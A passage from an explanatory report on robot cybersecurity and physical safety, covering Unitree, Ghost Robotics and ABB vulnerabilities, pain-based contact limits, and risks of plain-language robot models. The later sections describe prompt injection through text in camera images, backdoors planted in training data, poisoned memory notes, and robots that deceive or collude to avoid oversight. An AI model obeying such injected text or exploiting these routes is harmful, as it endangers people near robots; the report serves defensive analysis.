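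Unitree released V1.1.13 on 24 February 2026 to fix the flaw with altered routines. Laflamme expects the network flaw to remain in the EDU edition because of that edition's purpose, although he adds that this could change. Universities buy EDU robots to send them programs, and closing that channel would prevent this. But requiring developers to log in would keep out strangers on the campus network and take a student a few seconds. Running the programs without root access would restrict researchers more, because some research involves replacing the robot's low-level software.

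One of the G1 EDU flaws that Laflamme published on 27 August 2026 let an attacker start a takeover from Bluetooth range. The robot answered the first request of its Bluetooth set-up from any nearby device, without pairing, by sending an encrypted key that only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the service decrypted the key for anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking that the account owned the robot. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) adds that this key unlocked both the Bluetooth commands and the channel that sets up live connections to the robot. Programming errors in the Wi-Fi set-up software then gave Laflamme root access to the computer that runs the motors and the camera.

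A separate flaw was in the robot's chatbot, which accepts documents that extend its knowledge. The chatbot did not properly check where it stored them, so someone who could reach the robot's internal network could get root access without logging in. Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots with firmware versions from 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, according to *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Хакер.

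He also used a hacked G1 to attack another over Bluetooth. He tried this only with two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far such an attack would spread in a warehouse. Laflamme pointed out that an intruder could switch off collision detection or replace the AI models on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg).

Unitree fixed the cloud service first, adding the missing ownership check between 1 July and 6 August 2026. This broke Laflamme's demonstration before he published it, but an attacker can still start the same way with access to the owner's account or a key obtained earlier. The errors in the robot's own software needed new firmware. Modern Robotics reports that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, which is said to block the attack, but that Laflamme has not checked it. Unlike the cloud fix, which covered all owners at once, the firmware protects only those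 who install it.

Start-up checks and signed updates would not have kept Laflamme out of either robot, because he got in through flaws in Unitree's own software. But they could have limited which of his changes survived a restart.

### Reviewing programs in app marketplaces

Owners can also download other people's routines from a marketplace that Unitree runs. An altered routine is a much bigger problem if thousands of owners can install it. Laflamme reports that, along with the February fix, Unitree introduced strict criteria for reviewing uploaded scripts.

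A review can catch a script that obviously tries to open a connection or read files it doesn't need. It is less likely to catch an honest mistake, such as the flaw in ABB's web server. That server also kept circulating after ABB had withdrawn it. A robot would be better protected if it ran only programs signed by the marketplace and regularly fetched a list of the ones the marketplace had withdrawn. But the marketplace would then decide what every owner may run, so owners who write their own programs would need a way to approve them.

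Reviewing a program matters less if the program can do little harm. The Go2's service ran every routine with root access, so any harmful routine that a reviewer missed would have had full control of the robot's computer.

### An open control page on a military robot

Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a military robot, did not separate the rights to watch, steer and configure it. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), dated 27 July, describes an administration page that anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could use, without logging in, to watch the live camera, drive the robot, manage its sensors and trigger the emergency stop.

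NVD's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026) describes a link between operator and robot that had no cryptographic protection against forged or altered messages. An attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

Two of the same researchers, and a separate team, had found similar faults in an earlier version. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (October 2025) describes a command link over Wi-Fi and mobile networks that used no encryption and required no login. The robot also had network and USB sockets on its body that accepted any device. A soldier may have to leave such a robot unattended where someone could plug in a cable.

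INCIBE reported no fix in either advisory, and Modern Robotics found none on 4 December 2026. The two advisories cover different versions of the software, so some of the 2025 flaws may be gone. INCIBE records no attacks that used any of the flaws. Until Ghost Robotics provides a fix, an army can keep strangers away from the robot and its network, but it probably can't add the missing login itself.

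### What locks cost owners

Software signatures and start-up checks give control to whoever holds the signing keys, which is nearly always the maker. An owner who wants to fix a flaw, replace a failed part that needs new software, or find out what data the robot sends to the maker faces the same barriers as an intruder.

Repair becomes a serious problem when the maker loses interest or closes. Moran and colleagues advise that the last firmware a maker issues should have no expiry date, so that the device keeps working, though it will still have any flaws in that version. Legal duties to supply updates, where they exist, eventually end. Some makers don't fix flaws even while they are in business. IOActive says that four of the six makers it contacted in 2017 replied, and that two promised fixes they never delivered.

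Locks also hinder the people who find the flaws. Laflamme's work on the Go2 started from a jailbreak that a community of owners had developed to get around the maker's restrictions. Without it, Unitree might have learned of the programming flaws much later, or from an attack. The company has become easier to work with since 2025. That November it opened an official channel for security reports, and Laflamme found that its staff always answered promptly. But researchers still need a way to look for flaws before they can report them.

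Independent access also lets outsiders check what a maker tells its customers. According to Pandaily, Unitree has said that its robots work offline by default and, when connected, send only basic data such as serial numbers and their state of health. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took apart a Unitree G1, decrypted its configuration files and recorded its network traffic. He reports continuous connections that sent detailed data to outside servers without the user's consent, including sound, images and data about the robot's surroundings. IEEE Spectrum said more cautiously that the data could include these things. Mayoral-Vilches sells robot security products, so owners have reason to want a second opinion, but whoever provides it would have to get past the same encryption.

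Mayoral-Vilches also told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real". He advised owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch off Bluetooth as short-term measures.

Makers can correctly reply that these tools also help attackers. AHA! announced the Unitree update flaw along with a published tool that makes files the robots accept. Changing the software can also hurt people other than the owner. A hobbyist who removes the speed limit from a 41 kg humanoid endangers neighbours who had no say in the change.

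Much of this dispute is about who holds the signing keys. Signature checks work equally well with the maker's key, the owner's key or both. IETF's *A Firmware Update Architecture for IoT* (2020), a draft by Moran et al., allows a maker to keep full control over updates or to pass on to others the right to install, replace or delete keys. A robot that accepts updates signed with either its owner's or its maker's key can still reject updates signed with any other key.

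### Locked products, developer editions and a physical switch

A maker has three main ways to decide which owners may install their own software.

| | Locked product | Developer edition | Switch inside the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can install other software | Only the maker | Everyone who buys that edition | Whoever opens the casing |
| Protection against remote intruders | Depends on the maker's checks | Often weaker, as programming channels stay open | Same as a locked product until someone uses the switch |
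| Repair after the maker stops updates | Not possible without breaking the lock | Possible as far as the edition allows | Possible |
| Sign that the software may not be the maker's | None, if someone breaks the lock | The model name | A permanent mark |

Locked products suit owners who will never program the robot, provided the maker has built the checks properly and keeps issuing updates. The restrictions on Unitree's ordinary Go2 annoyed its owners but did not keep intruders out.

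Developer editions let the maker close the ordinary model without losing its research customers, but their openness is permanent and comes with the purchase. A company that buys an EDU robot for its extra sensors or computing power, puts it in a lobby and never writes code for it is exposed to the risks of that openness without using it. Buyers should give an EDU robot its own network and assume that anyone on that network can program it.

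With a physical switch, the decision can wait until an owner needs to change the software. Many Android phones offer a similar option in software. Unlocking the phone to change its operating system erases the user's data and makes a warning appear at every start. On a robot, the switch could sit behind a screwed panel. Using it would erase the stored maps, Wi-Fi passwords and cloud keys, permanently record in memory that the robot had been opened, and turn on a warning light that the start-up program controls. The robot would then accept software signed with a key that the owner supplies. It would still check signatures at start-up, so a remote intruder could not overwrite its software any more easily than a closed robot's.

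The mark protects other people. Someone who buys the robot second-hand can see that it may no longer run the maker's software, and a fleet's server can be set to reject it. The mark shows only that somebody opened the robot, not whether they repaired a fault or planted spyware. A visitor with a screwdriver could also use the switch in a few minutes, but the owner would find the light on and the maps gone. Makers might also use the mark as a reason to refuse unrelated repairs, which would discourage the owners the switch is meant for, so a buyer should ask about the warranty first.

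## Fixing limits that an intruder cannot lift

Signatures and separate rights make a takeover less likely but can't rule it out, so a designer should also reduce the harm a takeover can do. In the earlier example of an industrial arm, a smaller programming language cut the expected harm only from 0.5 to 0.4, because it limited one of two routes. If a limit holds however the intruder gets in, and cuts the harm of any takeover from 10 units to 2, the expected harm falls to 0.1.

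This only works if the intruder can't remove the limit after getting in.

### Five places to put a limit

If an intruder in another city has root access to the robot's main computer, how hard it is to remove a limit depends mostly on where the designer put it. The table starts with the limits that are hardest to remove.

| Where the limit is | Examples | What an intruder needs to remove it |
|---|---|---|
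| Body | Low mass, weak motors, no gripper, no camera | Someone on site to fit new parts |
| Wiring | Emergency stop that cuts motor power, switch that disconnects the microphone | Someone on site to change the wiring |
| Safety controller | Limits on speed, force or position | The controller's password, or a flaw in it |
| Main software | Speed setting, filter on commands | Nothing more than root access |
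| Cloud rule | List of commands the server will pass on | Any route to the robot that avoids the server |

A robot without a camera can't film anyone, and an intruder can't add a gripper over the internet. But the reviewer should judge the motors by the most speed and force they can physically deliver, because the maximum on a datasheet may be a software setting that an intruder might be able to change.

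A wired emergency stop cuts power to the motors, so it works even when an intruder controls the software. Yarbo's yard robots lacked this protection in practice, since Makris could restart one remotely after its owner had used the emergency shutdown. A wired switch can disconnect a microphone in the same way, whereas an app's mute button depends on the software. Someone has to be at the robot to use either wired switch.

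The safety controller is the hardest to rank. It can be almost as good as wiring if changing its settings requires turning a key on the cabinet. With a default password, as on the MiR100 hospital carrier, it is little better than the main software. Ransomware demonstrated on a Universal Robots arm could also switch off the normal safety configuration. Outside robotics, investigators in 2017 found Triton, malware that targeted the safety controllers of an industrial plant.

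Letting remote users tighten a limit but never loosen it can strengthen a safety controller. A technician then has to visit the robot to raise its speed limit, which takes time whenever a factory changes its production line.

A speed limit in the main software is convenient because it can respond to the situation. Some control methods give the robot a fixed energy budget, and others correct each command just enough to keep the robot within a safe speed. These methods guard against mistakes in the robot's normal program, but someone with root access can delete the code that implements them.

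A cloud rule does not stop a stranger who connects by Bluetooth. But the maker can change it for every robot at once, as SharkNinja did with its vacuums, so it is worth having alongside the other limits.

### Energy, force and pain

A robot with an effective mass of 20 kg at the point of contact has a kinetic energy (½mv²) of 0.625 joules at 0.25 metres per second, 10 joules at 1 metre per second and 40 joules at 2 metres per second. The energy is proportional to the mass and to the square of the speed, so doubling the speed quadruples it.

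Engineers use limits based on pain to judge how much pressure from a robot a person can take. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 areas of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. ISO used the results in ISO/TS 15066, its 2016 specification for collaborative robots. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that ISO carried the contact limits over unchanged into an annex of ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for industrial robot installations.

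The limit for hands and fingers under steady pressure is 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14 kg object, according to the gripper maker Robotiq in *Compliance of the Hand-E Gripper with ISO 10218-2:2025*. For a contact shorter than half a second, the limit is twice as high. The standard's annex containing these limits is not binding, but Robotiq calls them the industry benchmark.

A force limit becomes an energy limit if the engineer treats flesh as a spring. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores

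energy = F² ÷ 2k.

ISO/TS 15066 lists a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre for the human hand. At that stiffness, the hand can absorb about 0.13 joules under the limit for steady contact and 0.52 joules under the limit for brief contact.

Much less than the robot's full energy goes into a hand that is free to move, because the robot pushes it away. Zanella and colleagues give the energy that the flesh has to absorb as

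½ × (robot mass × body mass) ÷ (robot mass + body mass) × speed².

The masses here are effective masses, meaning the part of each body that takes part in the collision. ISO/TS 15066 uses 0.6 kg for a hand. If a table or a wall traps the hand, it can't recoil, and the flesh may have to absorb everything. For the 20 kg robot, the formulas give these results:

| Speed | Robot's energy | Into a free hand (limit 0.52 J) | Into a trapped hand (limit 0.13 J) |
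|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.625 J | 0.02 J | up to 0.625 J |
| 1 m/s | 10 J | 0.29 J | up to 10 J |
| 2 m/s | 40 J | 1.2 J | up to 40 J |

A robot moving at 1 metre per second can hit a free hand without exceeding the limit, but at 2 metres per second it cannot. If the hand is trapped, the robot exceeds the limit even at 0.25 metres per second and would have to slow to about 0.11. ISO/TS 15066 accounts for trapping in its force limits but not in its collision formula, and Zanella and colleagues recommend the stricter calculation wherever a person could be trapped.

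Speed matters less after contact, because the motors can keep pushing. A cobot normally senses the contact and stops. If an intruder has disabled that function, only the strength of the motors limits the force on a person's hand. To be safe after a takeover, a robot therefore needs weak motors as well as a low top speed.

These limits mark where pain begins, so exceeding one does not necessarily injure anyone. But the designer can't use a higher limit based on injury. Zanella and colleagues explain that reliable data on mild injuries hardly exist, since most estimates come from dead bodies, crash dummies and reconstructed accidents.

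The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, which covers the robots themselves, created Class I for machines weak enough to need less protection. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) lists the limits for this class as an arm mass of 10 kg, a force of 50 newtons and a speed of 0.25 metres per second. An arm within these limits has at most 0.31 joules of kinetic energy. All other industrial robots are in Class II, and IBF Solutions expects these to be the vast majority (*The new standards for industrial robots*).

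The safety functions of a Class II robot must reach performance level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Those of a Class I robot need only reach level b, which allows up to ten. The lower requirement gives makers a financial reason to build a weak body. But these levels describe how often equipment fails by accident, not how well it withstands an intruder.

### What gentle robots cost their owners

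A robot that can push with only 50 newtons can't lift much more than 5 kg, which is enough for small electronic parts but not for most metal castings. Even if the motors are strong enough, a heavier load makes a collision worse. ISO/TS 15066 estimates an arm's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the payload. An arm with 30 kg of moving parts therefore has an effective mass of 15 kg when empty and 30 kg with a 15 kg load, which lowers its safe speed by 29% where it could trap a hand.

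Slower movement also lengthens every cycle. Suppose an arm carries a part 1 metre, returns for the next one and spends 3 seconds per part on gripping and releasing. Ignoring acceleration, it handles 900 parts an hour at 2 metres per second, 720 at 1 metre per second and 327 at 0.25 metres per second, the speed limit of a Class I robot. Halving the top speed therefore reduces output by a fifth, while the Class I limit reduces it by almost two thirds.

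Rounded edges and padding are cheaper, and an intruder can't remove padding remotely. Where pressure limits a robot's speed, doubling the contact area allows it to move twice as fast, according to Zanella and colleagues.

A robot can also work at full speed while nobody is near and slow down when sensors detect a person. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) argues that sensors able to estimate a person's acceleration could raise productivity greatly by preventing unnecessary slowdowns. But an intruder who can blind the sensors or change the program could keep a heavy robot moving at full speed near people, so the monitoring belongs in the safety controller.

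The cheapest safeguard for a strong arm is often a fence with a gate that stops the motors when somebody opens it. The arm keeps its speed and payload, and the only drawback is that people cannot work beside it.

### What intruders could change on an industrial arm

In 2017, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues ran the founding experiment on such an arm, described in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*. They took over the controller of an ABB IRB 140, a six-joint arm that lifts 6 kg and has to work inside a cage. The whole installation cost about $75,000. They got in over the network without a valid password and could then alter files throughout the controller.

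One of these files held the settings that determine how firmly each joint follows its planned path. The researchers halved one setting for the first joint and had the arm draw a straight line. The arm strayed from the line by less than 2 millimetres. An operator standing beside it would not have noticed, according to the Black Hat version of the study, but such an error can ruin a part or weaken a weld in a car body. The arm's task program was unchanged, so a factory that checked only the program would have found nothing wrong.

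They also changed the display on the teach pendant, whose software was unsigned. The screen showed that the motors were off and the arm was under manual control when the motors were on and the arm was in automatic mode. Someone who trusted the screen might have walked up to an arm that an intruder was about to move.

The third change was to the calibration data, which tell the controller where each joint is. False values could drive the arm past its mechanical limits. The researchers prepared the files but did not start the robot, because they could not risk breaking it. A technician who normally operated the arm confirmed that starting it with those files would have been destructive.

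The researchers reported no way to alter the separate safety board remotely. The board consists mostly of relays and simple circuits, and users cannot program it. Wires connect it to the emergency stop, to the key switch that selects manual or automatic mode, and to the switch an operator must hold down while moving the arm by hand.

Quarta and colleagues were more worried about ABB's YuMi, a two-armed cobot that works without a cage. Its controller switched between manual and automatic mode in software, with no physical key. They had no YuMi to test, but its code suggested that an intruder could change the mode without the operator knowing.

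ABB patched or mitigated all the flaws. In a May 2017 reply, it added that the pendant's display is for information only and is not part of the safety system. Anyone who enters the fenced area in automatic mode triggers a protective stop, whatever the screen shows. This is a good answer for an installation that follows the standards. But the study also surveyed 20 robot users and researchers, a sample too small to describe the industry, and 60% of them had customised their safety measures, while about 30% found the default measures too limiting.

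In later tests, a properly configured safety system always stopped the arm that Maggi and Pogliani studied, but an intruder could switch off the protection on the UR3 and the MiR100. The reviewer therefore has to check, for each safety function, whether anyone can change it without touching the robot.

In 2017 the standards for industrial robots did not account for attackers, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition does. Makers must assess cyber threats and add protections, such as user authentication and encryption, where a threat could endanger people. They must also provide a way to verify the safety settings, such as a checksum. An intruder may be able to recalculate a checksum, so technicians should compare it with a record kept elsewhere.

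The testing company SGS (2026) announced that Dobot's CR 30H cobots had met all the cybersecurity requirements of the new edition, including protection of their configuration. SGS worked with Dobot to refine the design, so this was not a test by outsiders trying to break in.

According to IBF Solutions, EU authorities have presumed since 7 September 2026 that industrial robots built to the new standards meet the corresponding safety requirements. The standards exclude medical robots, service robots that deal with the public and household products, so they do not cover hospital carriers or robot mowers. ISO has drafted a report on safe limits for contact with any machinery, *Safety of machinery — Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts* (2025), but the draft went back to its committee and remains unpublished.

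### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Cutting the power is a good way to stop a fixed arm, since its brakes can hold the joints in place. A humanoid has to adjust its joints constantly to stay upright, so if it loses power it falls.

The fall can do more damage than the movement it was meant to stop. Suppose a humanoid weighs 41 kg, like the Unitree G1, and its centre of mass drops half a metre. Gravity releases

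41 × 9.8 × 0.5 ≈ 200 joules,

five times the energy of the 20 kg robot at 2 metres per second. Only part of this would go into a person underneath, but weaker motors would not reduce it, because the energy comes from the robot's weight and height.

An intruder can also use the emergency stop to attack people. If a two-legged robot had an open control page like the Vision 60's, a stranger could press the stop button there and make the robot fall on someone beside it.

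A better stop makes the robot kneel or sit before the power goes off. But kneeling requires working sensors, motors and balance software, and an intruder may already control the software. The designer could move the kneeling routine into the safety controller, but the controller would then have to do some of the balancing, and its program would no longer be small and simple, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

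Mechanical alternatives avoid this problem but have other drawbacks. Joints that resist movement when unpowered would let the legs fold slowly, though a robot in mid-stride could still tip over. Locking the joints would make it topple like a statue. A wide wheeled base does not fall when the power goes off, but it can't climb stairs. The simplest protection is to keep people further away than the robot is tall, which may work in a warehouse but not in a kitchen.

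IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, found that most robot standards assume a robot is fixed in place or stays upright without power. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of robots moving around, and the one for service robots does not cover factories.

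ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill these gaps for workplaces. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they move on legs, wheels or anything else (ISO, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*). Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told an industry conference that experts defined the category by the risk of falling because they could not easily agree on what a humanoid is (ZDNet Korea, *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, 2026).

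More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard. By June 2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, and Franklin gave May 2028 as the target publication date. ISO has published the draft's scope but not its rules for stopping, so it is not yet clear whether the standard will require a robot to be able to sit down safely after its main software fails.

The scope also excludes robots in homes and public places, and robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls. A second part will cover how companies install these robots.

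Research on humanoids has a similar gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies, most of them about physical safety and fewer about cybersecurity. A routine that lets a humanoid recover from a broken motor does not help if an intruder can switch the routine off.

### Harm that takes little force

A hijacked robot can do harm without touching anyone and while staying within every limit on force, speed and energy. A hospital carrier that moves slowly and stops for everyone can still take insulin to the wrong ward. A small household robot can film a bedroom or unlock the front door. The arm in Quarta and colleagues' study spoiled its work while moving at normal speed.

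Each of these harms needs its own limit. Leaving out the camera prevents filming, though leaving out the microphone may not prevent eavesdropping if the robot has a laser sensor. A nurse can scan the medicine's label before giving a dose, and the building can set its own lock not to open for a robot at night. An intruder who controls only the robot can't remove a check that runs on another machine.

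Contact limits also assume that the robot touches people with a reasonably blunt surface. A force of 50 newtons over 1 square centimetre gives a pressure of 50 newtons per square centimetre. If the robot applies the same force with 1 centimetre of a blade whose edge is 0.1 millimetres wide, the area is a hundredth of a square centimetre and the pressure is 5,000 newtons per square centimetre. Zanella and colleagues put the pressure of a needle that causes sharp pain at more than 1,000. So even a robot weak enough for Class I could cut someone badly.

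The 2025 standards partly reflect this, since ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot". Hartmann and colleagues explain that only an application can be collaborative, and that an application includes the workpiece, the tool and the task program. An arm that is safe when it hands a worker foam blocks may not be safe with sheet metal. An intruder who changes the task program may therefore invalidate the safety assessment without changing the limits on speed or force.

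A narrow robot's body can rule out most such changes. A carrier with only a drawer can't pick up a knife, and a suction cup shaped for one kind of carton won't hold much else. A household robot that empties the dishwasher needs hands that can hold knives, so its maker can't use this limit without giving up the job. The maker can filter the learned model's actions, but an intruder with root access can remove any filter that runs on the robot's main computer.

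## Limiting a robot that follows plain-language instructions

How far a maker can limit a generalist robot's learned model depends on how the model turns a request into movement.

### From a sentence to a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and a sentence and produces commands for a robot's motors. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one made by the start-up Physical Intelligence. Roughly 4 billion of the model's about 5 billion weights belong to a part that started out as Gemma 3, an AI model that relates pictures to text, and 860 million belong to a part that produces movement.

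If the instruction is "open the fridge door", the robot moves like this:

1. The robot collects images from up to four cameras, some earlier frames from each, and the positions of its joints.
2. The larger part of the model combines these with the sentence.
3. The smaller part starts from 50 random movement steps and adjusts them in five rounds until they form a plausible motion. Each step is a target position for the joints or the gripper.
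4. A simple controller drives the motors towards each target in turn.
5. After 15 or 25 steps, the robot drops the rest and continues with a new sequence based on newer images.

Most of the company's robots take 50 steps a second, so a new sequence takes over every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. For a longer job such as "clean the kitchen", another model supplies the short instructions one by one.

Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 mainly on recordings of robots and people doing tasks, with written descriptions. Training adjusts the weights to raise the average of

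log p(movement | images, joint positions, description),

which makes the recorded movements as probable as possible. Nobody writes a routine for opening fridges. A reviewer who reads the robot's code will find the program that runs the model, but no list of what the model can do.

The kind of general AI model that chats and writes code can now control robots too. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Apple's AMP1 system on several robot arms. In AMP1, such a model looks at the camera images, writes code to move the arm, checks the result and tries again. It had no demonstrations of the tasks to learn from.

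### Instructions as programs

An industrial arm needs a new program for each job, but a generalist robot can change jobs after a single sentence. The wording of the instruction matters much as code does. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* describes an early air fryer test in which the robot succeeded 5% of the time. After about half an hour spent improving the explanation of the task, it succeeded 95% of the time.

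An instruction can also override what the robot has learned to do. In the recordings used to train π0.7, robots clearing tables always put the rubbish in the bin and the dishes in a tub. When Ai and colleagues asked for the opposite, the model followed the instruction far better than the company's earlier models did. A café owner would welcome a robot that follows instructions, but a prankster could tell it to throw away the dishes. Such malicious reprogramming requires no knowledge of a programming language such as RAPID and no access to a factory's files.

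An instruction can also reach a robot as text in its camera images. KUKA's typed messages do not allow a word where a number should be, but a model that reads text in images has no such firm boundary between data and instructions. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes this problem in RoboRisk, a set of 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a real arm. In one task, the user asks the robot to put an apple in a basket, while a note in view contains an instruction to put a power bank in water.

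Zhu and colleagues found that the stronger models nearly always ignored such text. Outside the two weakest models, it succeeded once, when GPT-6.1 Sol picked up a knife instead of the ketchup. This is reassuring about careless or crude attempts, but less so about a determined attacker, who can keep trying.

### Poisoned data and replaced weights

An intruder can also change the model itself by tampering with its training data or replacing its weights. These changes differ from an instruction in how long they last and what would detect them.

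| | Instruction | Poisoned training data | Replaced weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | Anyone whose words reach the robot | Someone who supplies or alters training data | Someone who can write to the robot's storage or the maker's server |
| How long it lasts | Usually until the task ends | Until the maker retrains or replaces the model | Until someone restores the original file |
| Robots affected | Those that receive the instruction | Every robot that uses the model | One robot, or all that rely on the same server |
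| Does a signature on the weights help? | No | No, since the maker signs the poisoned model | Yes, if the robot or server checks it |

Sinha and colleagues explain that a VLA can inherit a hidden fault from the language model it started from. For example, someone could plant text in the pre-training data that makes the model act less cautiously whenever a harmless-looking phrase appears. Robot makers often can't inspect the data used to train a model they adopt. The people who record robot demonstrations could also poison the demonstrations.

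The later stages of training are easier to check than the original model's training, which used more web text than anyone could read. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's on-device VLA typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot. A person could watch 200 short recordings in a day or two.

Signed updates, like those used for firmware, protect weights stored on the robot. But Sinha and colleagues point out that many models are too large to store there and run in the cloud instead. The maker is then responsible for the weights of these models, and the robot cannot check them.

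Memory can give an instruction a lasting effect on a robot's behaviour. Bagherieh and colleagues gave the model AMP1 a store of notes in which it recorded what had worked and what had not. After it practised individual two-armed tasks, its success rate in new layouts rose from 26.4% to 84.1%, with no change to its weights. A false note could therefore outlast the conversation that produced it, and checking a signature on the weights would not detect it. An owner could clear the memory after a suspected takeover, but would also lose the improvement. Keeping dated copies of the notes would let the owner restore an earlier version.

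### Hazards that need no intruder

Sinha and colleagues sort the risks of generalist robots into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors.

Contextual hazards depend on the situation. Some are physical, such as collisions, falls and excessive force, and engineers have good mathematical methods for these. Others depend on what things mean. A blanket is safe on a bed but dangerous on a space heater, and a whole blueberry is a snack for an adult but a choking hazard for a one-year-old. Sinha and colleagues doubt that anyone could list rules for all such hazards in advance.

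Misalignment means that the robot's behaviour conflicts with what people want or society accepts, even though the user meant no harm. The robot may plan something it should not do, such as cutting a building's power outside scheduled maintenance. It may also plan correctly but carry out the plan badly, such as by crushing a bag of crisps when picking it up. Its stated reasoning may not match its movements, which makes the explanation useless to a supervisor. Misalignment also includes rude gestures and more speculative dangers, such as robots that deceive people or collude to avoid oversight.

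Adversarial actors either misuse the robot's intended abilities or attack its software, sensors and data. Only this category can involve a takeover.

The same harmful act can fall into any of the three categories. A robot may drop a phone into water because it failed to recognise the phone, because a careless owner told it to, or because an intruder did. A limit that keeps electronics out of water covers all three cases, provided the intruder can't remove it. This is a practical reason to limit outcomes as well as check who is giving the orders.

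### More skills and the attack surface

In discussing misuse, Sinha and colleagues write that robots' attack surface "scales with their skill repertoire." The claim holds up well there because skills can be combined. A robot with 10 skills has 1,000 possible three-step sequences (10³), and one with 20 skills has 8,000. Most are harmless or pointless, but a reviewer can't test them all, and somebody may find a harmful one that the maker never considered.

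The claim is much less convincing for software flaws. π0.7 uses the same model to make espresso and do laundry, so adding a skill changes the model's weights and may add no code. The Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's G1 would have been just as exploitable if the robot's only skill had been waving.

Tools and connections do add new ways for outsiders to interfere with a robot. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind planning model that can call Google Search or any function a developer supplies. Each function is more code to check, and search results contain text written by strangers. Makers tend to add such tools along with new skills, which may be why robots' skills and how exposed they are to interference seem to grow together.

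Generality also changes what an intruder can do after taking over a robot. Someone who teleoperates a humanoid has to steer it, which takes practice and occupies one person per robot. If the robots run a generalist model, the intruder could send the same plain-language instruction to a thousand of them and leave the movements to the model.

More capable models cause fewer accidents. In simulated RoboRisk runs with no added safeguards, GPT-6 Luna caused or risked harm 61.2% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the stronger GPT-6 Astra. Zhu and colleagues suggest that better spatial reasoning is one reason. Choosing a weaker model to make a robot safer could therefore lead to more spills and collisions.

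### What generality buys

The most direct comparison between one general model and several narrow ones comes from Physical Intelligence, which had tuned separate models for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. Ai and colleagues found that the company's general model, π0.7, performed about as well as each of them, and finished more boxes and more laundry per hour. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM like generalization flaws included*, π0.7 also folded T-shirts with 80% success on a pair of industrial arms that the company had never recorded folding anything. Experienced people who steered the same arms by remote control did about as well on their first attempts.

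Other comparisons of general and specialist models have produced conflicting results. *Colosseum V2* (2026) compared π0.5, an older relative of π0.7, with ACT, a smaller model trained for single tasks. In unchanged scenes, ACT succeeded in 29.2% of one-armed tasks and 44.5% of two-armed tasks, while π0.5 succeeded in 21.2% and 12.6%. But π0.5 coped better when the scene changed. In *Qwen-VLA* (2026), by contrast, one model trained on many robots beat most of the specialists tuned for each benchmark. The training set-ups differed in both comparisons, so neither result is conclusive. Still, a factory where the parts always arrive in the same place has less to gain from a general model than a household does.

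The gain is largest on unfamiliar tasks. On RoboLab-120, a benchmark of 120 simulated tasks, AMP1 succeeded in 85.6% of attempts without practice, compared with 49.2% for the best VLA on the public leaderboard. Bagherieh and colleagues then ran 12 tasks on a real arm, such as nesting cups and sorting tools, nine times each. AMP1 succeeded in 104 of the 108 trials, while two leading learned policies succeeded in 49 and 30. This comparison slightly favoured AMP1 because it could recover from controller errors that ended the other systems' trials.

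AMP1 took 280 seconds on average in its successful trials, and the arm spent 211 of those seconds waiting for the model. The faster of the two competitors took 44 seconds when it succeeded.

Success also depends heavily on the test and the model. The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that the best models reached only 17% to 23% on three broad benchmarks that involve varied settings or active exploration. In *ManipScope* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 76% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 24% on the same tasks. AMP1's score on RoboLab-120 ranged from 35.2% with an older model to 85.6% with the best one. If an owner switches to a newer model, the same arm may gain abilities that nobody considered when reviewing it.

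Some of these abilities surprise even the developers. AMP1 pushed a book to the edge of a table to get a grip on it, and lifted a large fruit by sliding the gripper underneath like a forklift. Nobody had programmed or described either technique. Such unplanned abilities make a robot more useful but also harder to predict, and so harder to control.

### A fixed list of permitted skills

Makers can limit a generalist robot by restricting it to a list of skills, giving it written rules, having a second model check its plans, filtering its movements or requiring a person to confirm its actions. Attackers may still get past these safeguards. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) note in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that researchers have already bypassed the safeguards of language models on commercial robots.

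A skill list limits the model to actions that a developer has approved. Gemini Robotics ER 2 works roughly this way, moving a robot by calling tools that the developer has declared, such as "navigate" or "pick up". But a declared tool can itself be a vision-language-action (VLA) model, and if that tool accepts any sentence as an instruction, the list hardly limits what the robot can be told to do.

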